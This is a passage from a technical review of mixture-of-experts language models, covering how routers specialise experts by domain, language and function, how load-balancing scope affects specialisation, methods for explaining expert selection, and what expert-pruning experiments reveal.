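Few pairs of OLMoE's experts ran on the same token much more often than expected by chance. Experts 23 and 48 in layer 7, which both favour connecting words, were an exception, with a co-activation of 60% compared with 11% by chance. Low co-activation doesn't show that experts have little redundancy, because two nearly identical experts could always run on different tokens. The developers nonetheless infer little redundancy from the generally low values.

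Router saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of training and up to 80% by 40% of training. Routing settled earliest in the later layers and by far the most slowly in the first layer, where the paper reports the strongest domain preference. Instruction tuning barely changed how evenly the experts were used, even though the developers switched off the balancing loss for it.

### The same word in two senses

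Comparing whole sources can't isolate the effect of meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested this effect with 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has different meanings in a sentence about carrying camping gear and one about sound carrying over water.

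The researchers asked each model to define the target word in its context and supplied the beginning of the answer, so that the prompt ended with that word. The words just before this final occurrence were therefore the same in every prompt for a given model, unlike in the "bank" and "apple" examples.

They then compared the experts selected for the two sentences. If o is the number of shared experts, their score is

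overlap = (o/k − k/E) / (1 − k/E)

A score of zero is the level expected by chance with equal loads, and a score of one means the two sets are identical.

All six models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick) had a higher average overlap when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001). The effect was small, with differences between same-sense and different-sense pairs of at most about 0.06. For DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 experts, a difference of 0.06 is about half an expert per layer. For Mixtral it is 0.09 of an expert, or one more shared expert in every eleven comparisons.

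A second experiment replaced one word in an otherwise unchanged sentence, using examples from SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions. In one example, "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" is replaced with either "splendid" or "notable". The experts for the original word overlapped more with those for the closer substitute, again in all six models (p < 0.0001). A router could produce this result without using context, because "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar vectors before the model processes the surrounding words. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that routing depends on context.

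Even the first experiment's result has other possible explanations. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are more likely to be about the same subject, so the router may be responding to the subject rather than the sense. The prompt also asks for a definition, so the model's routing at the last word may reflect preparation to explain the word's meaning more than it would during ordinary reading.

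Olson and colleagues found the largest differences in the middle layers, and generally in the larger models, with Llama 4 Scout as an exception. They suggest that models with 8 to 32 experts may have had too few to specialise by meaning. But both Mixtral models showed a significant effect with only eight experts, so a small effect doesn't require many experts. With six models from three developers, it's hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training.

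### Domains compared on the same tokens

Zhou and colleagues held vocabulary fixed more literally, but they measured the neurons inside experts, not the experts themselves. They used four kinds of text (mathematics, medicine, general chat and Chinese), each as both open-ended generation and multiple-choice questions. Code was a ninth group, and they split each group in half by document to get 18.

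For each neuron, they calculated its importance to a group of texts:

importance = √( Σ (gate weight × activation)² ) × length of the neuron's output vector

The sum runs over the tokens that the router sent to the neuron's expert. The researchers took the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group, then compared these sets between the two halves of one domain and between different domains. Random sets would overlap by about 6.25%.

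Next, they repeated the comparison using only the vocabulary entries that occur in all 18 groups.

| Model | All tokens: same domain | All tokens: different domains | Shared tokens: same domain | Shared tokens: different domains | Gap retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% | 90.6% |
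| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% | 87.8% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 73.9% |

In OLMoE, the overlap between different domains doubled from 23.68% to 48.24% when only shared tokens were compared, so vocabulary accounts for a good part of the original difference. But two halves of the same domain overlapped by 85.66%, which leaves a gap of 37 percentage points on identical tokens, compared with 51 points on all tokens. In the other five models, an even larger share of the gap remained. If a token's identity alone determined which neurons mattered, there would be almost no gap on shared tokens.

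These tokens are a narrow sample. OLMoE had only eight such entries, covering about 11% of token positions. An entry that occurs in Chinese, code and English medical questions is probably a punctuation mark, digit or line break. The format of the text could also matter as much as its subject. For example, a line break between answer options has a different role from one between paragraphs. Averaged over the six models, the important neurons overlapped by only 35% between the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of one subject, but by more than 60% between two samples in the same format.

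A comma can activate different sets of neurons in different domains for two reasons. The router may send the comma to different experts, or to the same expert, where the changed hidden state activates different neurons. The shared-token comparison doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

For all tokens, Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between domains routing could explain. The estimate assumes that neurons within an expert have the same order of importance in every domain, and that only the number of important neurons in each expert changes. Under this assumption, the important neurons of different domains in OLMoE would overlap by about 40%. The observed overlap is 24%, so domains use different neurons even within the experts they share. Two samples of one domain overlap by 74%, far more than 40%, so domains also do much of their important computation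 in different experts.

Expert selections also differed by domain. The researchers used half of the documents to find experts with a disproportionate number of neurons important to only one domain, then counted how often the routers selected these experts in the other half.

| Model | Share of experts linked to a domain | Their share of selections in that domain | Their share in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
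| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
| OLMoE | 17.5% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

This is good evidence that the preferences are real, because the experts were chosen on one set of documents and tested on another. However, the test includes all tokens, so vocabulary could still cause much of the difference, especially for code and Chinese. Even in Qwen3, 60% of a domain's selections go to experts with no special link to it.

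Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in domains or tokens. That could reconcile some of these findings. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would receive much more arXiv text than fiction without holding any knowledge of physics. It would also process a token in arXiv text when a different expert processes the same token in a novel.

### Language experts

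Of all domains, language is the hardest to separate from vocabulary, because languages in different scripts share few tokens. *ST-MoE* found no experts that specialized in a single language, while *OpenMoE* found clear differences in routing between languages and attributed them to token IDs.

In OLMoE, expert 27 in layer 7 appears to specialize in non-Latin scripts. Its tokens include Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, and its vocabulary preference, which averaged about 90%, was the strongest among the experts the developers plotted. This expert and one in layer 15 together process a substantial share of Wikipedia tokens, perhaps because Wikipedia articles often give names in their original script. But OLMoE was trained mostly on English, and a single expert for non-Latin scripts is different from separate experts for Russian and Hindi.

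Zhou and colleagues' comparison of neuron sets suggests that a model's familiarity with a language affects which groups of text use similar neurons. In OLMoE, the neurons for the two Chinese groups overlapped most, at 61%. In each of the other five models, all from Chinese developers, the neurons for the two medical groups overlapped most, at 41% to 52%. A language that a model has seldom seen may function as a single topic, whereas text in a familiar language spans every topic.

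*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that languages the model doesn't understand, such as Bambara, don't activate experts similar to those its strongest languages use. When the researchers steered the router towards the experts that English activates, the score on Bengali school mathematics problems rose from 0.776 to 0.824. This is encouraging, but the gain is only 12 of the benchmark's 250 Bengali problems, so chance may have contributed. If the gain is real, the experts that helped aren't specific to English.

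*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* studies six mixture-of-experts architectures, splitting each hidden state into a part that affects the router's choice and a part that doesn't. According to the paper, the second part preserves language, token identity and position, while the sequence of experts across layers groups tokens by function, even across languages. The router must still receive some information about token identity, because Nuriyev and Kulp recovered more than 90% of tokens from expert selections. Translations of a word may often take similar but distinguishable routes, which would also explain why single-language experts are hard to find.

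### Why OLMoE and Mixtral differ

*OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* both suggest that Mixtral specialises less because its developers reportedly upcycled it from a dense model. Another possible explanation is the number of experts, since Dai and colleagues argued that many small experts can specialise more than a few large ones.

"OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" reports experiments on both design choices, measuring prediction error and benchmark scores. A model trained from scratch caught up with an upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and overtook it at around 600 billion. Going from eight experts to 32 smaller ones, with the same amount of computation, improved two benchmarks by about 10%, and going to 64 added another 1% to 2%. These results support OLMoE's design, but they don't test either explanation for the difference in routing because the experiments didn't measure domain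 specialisation.

*ReMoE* (2024) trains small models with eight experts and measures their routing on six sources of text. With standard routing, most experts processed a roughly equal share of each source, as in Mixtral, so training from scratch was not enough to produce domain experts here. The paper's design, ReLU routing, runs every expert whose score is above zero, so the number of active experts can vary between tokens. With this design, one expert in layer 5 received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange, and a much smaller share of those from the other three sources. Some of that difference might arise because arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange activate more experts per token. Still, it suggests that eight experts can specialise by domain if the routing method allows it.

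Qwen1.5-MoE provides the missing combination, since it has 60 small experts and, according to *OLMoE*, Alibaba upcycled its models of that generation.

| | Eight large experts | 60 or more small experts |
|---|---|---|
| Upcycled from a dense model | Mixtral (reportedly): little domain preference | Qwen1.5-MoE: weak preference |
| Trained from scratch | Standard model in *ReMoE*: little preference | OLMoE: strong preference |

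This pattern would make sense if, under standard routing, strong domain preferences required both many small experts and training from scratch. But the four models also differ in size, data and balancing, and different researchers measured them differently. Qwen1.5-MoE's preferences look stronger when measured by gate weight than by how often each expert is selected. A proper test would train four versions of one model and record their routing on the same text, with vocabulary held fixed.

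Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated features than neurons in dense models do, and that the difference grows as routing becomes sparser. This gives some indirect support for an effect of sparsity, but an expert with specialised neurons can still receive text from every domain.

### How balancing over small batches discourages domain experts

How developers balance load could also make models differ. Qiu and colleagues found that clear domain experts emerged only when they balanced load over the global batch. Falke and colleagues then built a testbed where the best division of work is approximately known, so they could measure how close a router gets to it under different balancing methods.

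The testbed's eight Wikipedia languages are German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The standard model has one layer with 32 experts and selects four per token, so each language can have four experts to itself.

A simple calculation shows why the number of sequences matters. Suppose the router has learned this division perfectly and spreads each language evenly over its four experts. If each training sequence contains one randomly chosen language, and the balancing loss covers n sequences at a time, its expected value is

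loss = α · (1 + 7/n)

A router that ignored language and used all 32 experts evenly would have a loss of α. The language-based router has eight times that loss when n is 1, because a German sequence uses only four experts. The same routing gives a factor of about 1.9 with eight sequences and 1.1 with 64, so the penalty for specialising almost disappears.

Falke and colleagues tested 98 configurations that balanced expert load over 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences. When they balanced over one sequence, weakening the balancing loss made the experts more specialised but left more of them underused, and this trade-off was almost linear. Balancing over more sequences allowed the model to specialise more while still using its experts evenly. Validation loss was strongly related to how well a model combined specialisation with even expert use.

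The balancing method mattered much less. The researchers compared the auxiliary loss, a correction bias like DeepSeek's, and two algorithms that distribute tokens evenly or nearly evenly. All worked well when the scope was large enough. Qiu and colleagues found that the correction bias and the auxiliary loss performed equally well at the same scope, and the researchers confirmed this in their testbed. DeepSeek's developers had presented the bias as better, but much of its apparent advantage probably came from balancing over more text.

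The researchers built a reference router that sends tokens to the experts assigned to their language. Forcing every token this way gave the worst validation loss of the settings they compared. The best result came from forcing only the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to one language, and letting the router choose freely for the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names. This version outperformed all the learned routers they tested. Experts specialized by domain can therefore improve a model, but mainly for tokens specific to a domain.

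Specialisation also loses its benefit if each expert can process only a limited number of tokens from a small local batch. In a batch of German text, the four German experts would each receive a quarter of the selections, eight times their even share of 1/32. If the limit were twice the even share, the layer would drop three quarters of the selections. Under such strict limits, the models with the lowest validation loss used all experts evenly and specialised little.

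The main findings held in a model 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters. But languages in different scripts are the easiest domains for a router to separate, and the effect could be weaker for legal and medical English, which share most of their tokens. It is also unclear how much balancing contributed to the difference between OLMoE and Mixtral. OLMoE developed strong domain preferences despite training with a standard balancing loss at the usual weight of 0.01, so the loss alone doesn't prevent them.

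## Explaining why a router picks an expert

A plain softmax router picks the experts with the highest logits, so the logits explain its choice exactly. But the router computes them from a hidden state, which in OLMoE is a list of 2,048 numbers with no obvious meaning, so they don't show what in the text led the router to pick expert 5. Token lists and domain shares are easier to read, but they leave a lot unexplained, since the same token can go to different experts and most experts receive text from every source.

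Two papers from 2026 use a language model to describe each expert, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Herbst and colleagues find that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues find that a typical expert serves unrelated features, such as words for bruises and names of electronic components.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

RouterInterp, a method Lasy and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, ideally responds to a single concept. The individual numbers in a hidden state often respond to several unrelated concepts, because language models seem to represent many more concepts than their hidden states have numbers, an effect known as superposition.

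The autoencoder first encodes the hidden state x and then decodes it:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here z has one value per feature, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the hidden state, and b and c are learned constants. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. The OLMoE autoencoders have 32,768 features, with 32 active for each token. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers used published autoencoders with 131,072 features, typically with 64 or 128 active.

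In OLMoE, the reconstruction misses 0.7% of the variance in layer 3 and 22% in layer 15. The autoencoders also read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the features lack anything that attention brings in from other tokens at that layer.

### From features to a written explanation

RouterInterp next estimates how much each feature contributes to an expert's margin over the selection cut-off. The estimate for expert i and feature f is

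contribution = z_f · (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

where z_f is the feature's value, d_f is its direction, and ∇mᵢ is the gradient of the margin, which describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, expert 2 has a margin of 0.5. If a feature contributes 0.7 to that margin, removing it would change the margin to about −0.2, and the router would select expert 3 instead.

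A feature that helps an expert on every token doesn't explain why the router selects that expert for some tokens and not others. RouterInterp therefore scores each feature by averaging its positive contributions over the tokens routed to the expert and subtracting the average over all other tokens. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

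For each of these features, the researchers collect two sets of passages in which the feature is active: one where the router selects the expert and one where it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5 reads both sets and writes one description of when the router selects the expert. The second set helps the description cover the context that affects the router's choice, beyond the feature itself.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then receives the description and 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the router selected the expert for at least one token, and those tokens are highlighted. In the other 85, the router never selected the expert, and the highlighted tokens are random. The model judges whether a highlighted token fits the description in its context. To check these judgements, two people each labelled 150 passages. They agreed with each other on 81% and with the model on 86%. The model is therefore a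 reasonable substitute for a human reader, although people often disagree about whether a description fits.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (of the passages the model flagged, the share that used the expert) with recall (of the passages that used the expert, the share the model flagged). Flagging every passage would score 0.26.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
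|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert changes the hidden state most | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages where the router scores the expert highest | 0.42 | not reported |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token list is a weak baseline because it involves no language model. The fairest comparison for gpt-oss is with the passages ranked by router score, because a language model writes those descriptions too. RouterInterp's advantage shrinks there from about 0.19 to 0.07. Its higher precision, 0.47 against 0.30, suggests that the advantage doesn't come from accidental matches. Its descriptions list many separate contexts, which gives them more chances to match a passage by accident, but such matches would raise recall at the expense of precision.

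The model still makes many errors at these scores. On gpt-oss, it typically recognises about ten of the 15 passages that use the expert and wrongly flags about 11 of the other 85. The test is also easier than predicting the route of each token, because the negative passages never use the expert.

Describing features in words loses some information. Lasy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict each token's experts from all its active features. These reached an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss and 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.30 and 0.56 respectively, which suggests that token identity determines much less of the routing in gpt-oss than in OLMoE. The method depends on a good autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss, where the reconstruction is worst, a classifier that used the largest raw numbers in the hidden state scored 0.56, while one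 that used the features scored only 0.44.

### Eleven clusters instead of one

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about specialisation. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's features share a subject, so a medical expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles narrow features with no common subject.

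To test them, the researchers had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by similarity of meaning. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. One coherent domain should give one cluster. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters gives

50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so an expert's features are more alike than a random set but far from sharing a single subject.

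The description of a randomly chosen expert from layer 12 of gpt-oss covers a mixture of words such as "bruised" and "blister", the last parts of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors. It also includes "technical and structured writing", which ranges over code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms and would fit much of the test text. A category that broad can raise an explanation's recall while adding little information about the expert.

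I expect even a real domain expert to score above one. Medical text, for example, contains drug names, measurements and citations, and descriptions of these could easily fall into different clusters.

So a count of one is too strict a prediction. The count also treats all 20 features equally, so an expert used mostly for one subject could still have a count of 11. Because each feature goes to only one expert, the legal features would be split between two experts that both handle law, and other features would fill the rest of their lists. The result is good evidence against experts with a single narrow subject, but weaker evidence that no subject dominates within an expert.

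The researchers' comparison of Pile sources, which follows the one for Mixtral, supports the same conclusion. In layers 4, 12 and 20 of gpt-oss, the preference ratios clustered around the chance level of one, although a few experts had clear peaks for GitHub or arXiv. If experts matched the sources, most ratios would be close to zero and a few would be very high. This rules out a general specialisation by source, but it can't distinguish an expert with many unrelated features from one that handles a grammatical pattern found in every source.

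### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect such mixtures. The first comes from work on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that two features can share neurons with little interference if they are rarely active together. A token is seldom about both bruises and diodes, so an expert could use the same neurons for both. Features for anatomy and disease are active together more often, so they would interfere more if they shared neurons. Routing related features to different experts would therefore reduce interference.

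The cluster counts don't fit this argument very well. If interference were the main influence, training would push related features apart, and an expert's features should fall into at least as many clusters as random ones, but they fall into fewer. There is likely an opposing pressure to group related features, because related inputs often need similar processing and it is more efficient for one expert to learn it than for several to learn it separately. Features with similar descriptions also aren't necessarily active on the same tokens. A direct test of the argument would compare how often features from the same expert are active together with how often features from different experts are.

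The second argument, that load balancing spreads each subject over many experts, requires small batches, but OLMoE's contain four million tokens. The argument depends on how many different texts each batch contains, not on the batch's share of the training data, which Lasy and colleagues point out is less than a millionth. Four million tokens make a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens, enough for a good mixture of subjects. By the earlier calculation for eight languages, balancing over a thousand texts would add less than 1% to the balancing loss of a perfectly specialised router.

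The argument could still hold if OLMoE's training software divided each batch among many processors and balanced each part separately, as Qiu and colleagues found most software did. But the size of the full batch does not support it. Applying RouterInterp to otherwise identical models that balanced over different numbers of texts would show whether balancing over fewer texts produces more mixed experts.

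### What an expert receives and what it writes

Herbst and colleagues start from the other end of the expert. They argue that the tokens an expert receives can be a poor guide to its function, and that its effect on the hidden state is more informative. They measure the size of that effect as

gate weight × length of the expert's output vector.

For each expert, they found the passages with the highest values in about two million tokens of text. To see which tokens the expert makes more likely, they also multiplied its output by the matrix that turns a final hidden state into next-token scores, a technique known as the logit lens. They then gave 20 passages and the promoted tokens to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which generated a one-sentence label.

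The researchers also measured specialisation without labels. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. The comparison uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions with nothing in common, and they subtracted the value expected from sampling noise. They calculated one score for the tokens an expert receives and another for the tokens it promotes. Here are three OLMoE experts, with layers counted from zero:

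| Expert | Label, shortened | Received tokens, 10 clusters | Received tokens, 5,000 clusters | Promoted tokens, 10 clusters | Promoted tokens, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | closes LaTeX environments | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

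The tokens an expert receives can differ from the tokens it promotes. Expert 59 mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a list of them would make it look like a grammar expert, but it promotes "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Expert 60 receives a distinctive set of name fragments but promotes a fairly varied set of tokens.

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. However, using finer clusters tends to increase the divergence between any two distributions, so the higher score isn't enough by itself to show this. The comparison with received tokens is more convincing, because going from ten to 5,000 clusters raises expert 17's score by 0.30 for promoted tokens but only 0.05 for received ones.

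Their claim that experts contain cleaner neurons than dense models rests on a separate test. For 58 concepts, such as verbs or LaTeX subscripts, they trained classifiers to recognise the concept from between one and 64 neurons. In experts, a single neuron often worked almost as well as many. But the researchers reported the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts for each concept, whereas the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 layers to choose from. They also used only tokens routed to that expert. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept scores 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens, part of the apparent advantage comes from the router's sorting rather than the neurons.

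### Why the two papers' scores can't be compared

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, compared with RouterInterp's 0.49 and 0.60, but this doesn't mean that their labels are better. They tested each label on ten passages that used the expert and ten that didn't, so flagging every passage scores 0.67 on their test, compared with 0.26 on RouterInterp's. On gpt-oss, RouterInterp typically has a recall of 0.64 and raises false alarms on about 13% of negative passages, which gives an F1 of 0.54. The same recall and false-alarm rate would give 0.72 with ten passages of each kind.

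The test passages also differ. Herbst and colleagues drew both the explainer's examples and the positive test passages from the 40 that the expert affected most strongly. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of two million tokens, so the test covers only a tiny part of the tokens it processes. Lasy and colleagues tested a wider range of passages and told their scoring model to reject matches based only on shared tokens. On this test, the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.38 on gpt-oss and 0.31 on OLMoE. The descriptions of 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

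One failure that Herbst and colleagues describe has the same cause. Their explainer labelled an expert as predicting verbs of achievement after words such as "can" or "to", because "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in its examples. The expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "call" and "pull", so the label matched only one of the ten test passages that used the expert.

The two conclusions are therefore largely compatible. An expert can have its strongest effect when it closes LaTeX brackets and a weaker effect on many unrelated tokens. Unrelated inputs may even need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need, and neither paper tests this.

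### Prediction and cause

A description can predict routing without identifying its cause. If medical text often contains both Latin words and measurements, a description that mentions only Latin words could predict an expert that responds to the measurements. RouterInterp reduces this risk by choosing features for their estimated effect on the margin, which worked better than choosing features that tend to be active with the expert. But the estimate is based on the gradient, and it ignores the autoencoder's errors and the possibility that removing a feature changes which rival expert is at the cut-off. Removing the feature and running the router again would be a stronger test.

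What causes a router to pick an expert is also different from how that expert affects the model's answer. Herbst and colleagues tried to connect their labels to the output by writing sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each and ranked the experts in a layer by their direct contribution to the target word's score. The tested expert usually ranked first or among the top eight.

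A place in the top eight means little here. Only eight experts run for each token and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. The control result is also less impressive than it looks, because the experts were absent from 80% of sentences written for other experts, while random selection would leave an expert out 87.5% of the time. The test supports the labels as predictions of when an expert will run, but it doesn't show that the model needs the expert, because the researchers never removed one.

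### What removing experts adds

Developers have long removed experts for practical reasons. *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) describes fine-tuning a model for one task while dropping all but the most "professional" expert, to make the model faster. This kind of pruning also tests whether a model needs the experts that its routing record associates with a task.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, ran this experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer. They ranked each layer's experts by summed gate weight on mathematics, code and science problems. Then they removed the experts in the top 128 for one subject but not the other two.

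| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Those specific to mathematics | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Those specific to code | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Those specific to science | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Each removal clearly hurt its own subject and hardly affected the others. This is much stronger evidence than a difference in routing, because general damage to the model would have lowered all three scores. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the 9.75-point drop is about three problems. The losses are also moderate, since the model kept more than 80% of its science score without its science-specific experts.

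A moderate loss partly results from how pruning works. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the router replaces a removed expert with the next candidate, and that renormalisation changes the weights of the others. In the example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, removing expert 2 brings in expert 3 with a weight of 0.18 and raises expert 1's weight from 0.73 to 0.82. The test therefore compares expert 2 with its substitute. If the score hardly changes, expert 2 may have been useful but replaceable.

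Pruning also tests which records best indicate an expert's importance. When Dong and colleagues kept only half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, the model scored 8.3 in mathematics with a random half, 19.3 with the most frequently selected half, and 70.1 with the half that had the highest summed gate weights. Their own method multiplies the gate weight by the length of the expert's output vector, as Herbst and colleagues do, and gives more weight to tokens that the layer changes most. It scored 79.2, slightly above the full model. Selection counts worked better in DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same design but isn't a reasoning model. Choosing experts by selection count there preserved the full model's mathematics score.

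The choice of text matters as much. Choosing the experts from mathematics problems together with the model's own solutions gave the score of 79.2. Using the problems alone gave 66.0, and using mathematical text of the kind found in training data only 29.3. The "mathematics" experts in this experiment are those that matter for solving competition problems in DeepSeek-R1's style, and a record made from textbooks would have missed many of them.

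### Needed for a task, but not only for that task

The same experiments can make experts look more specialised than they are. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and code generation scores fell by at most two percentage points. This shows that the models can write code without the removed experts, but not that the remaining experts are only for code, because the test didn't measure what else they do.

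Lasy and colleagues defend their hypothesis by arguing that an expert that runs often on Spanish text may also serve many other features, and Spanish may be a small part of what it does. Removing that expert would damage the model's Spanish under either hypothesis.

Dong and colleagues kept the half of DeepSeek-R1's experts that scored highest for mathematics and tested the model on other subjects. It scored 46.1 on code, compared with 63.3 for the full model, so the mathematics half contains much of what the model needs for programming. On a medical licensing exam, the score fell from 92.7 to 46.4, below the 57.7 of a model with a random half of its experts. This suggests that many experts that are important for medicine matter little for mathematics.

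Some experts matter for nearly everything a model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 59.9 after removing them, compared with 8.7 after removing three other experts from the last layer. A researcher who removed one of the super experts and tested only mathematics could easily mistake it for a mathematics expert.

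Testing experts one at a time can also miss how they work together. If two experts can replace each other, removing one does little damage, but removing both may do a lot. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, account for these interactions when choosing which experts to remove. Their method preserved performance better than methods that score each expert separately, and its advantage was greatest when they removed many experts and tested the model on difficult, multi-step tasks.
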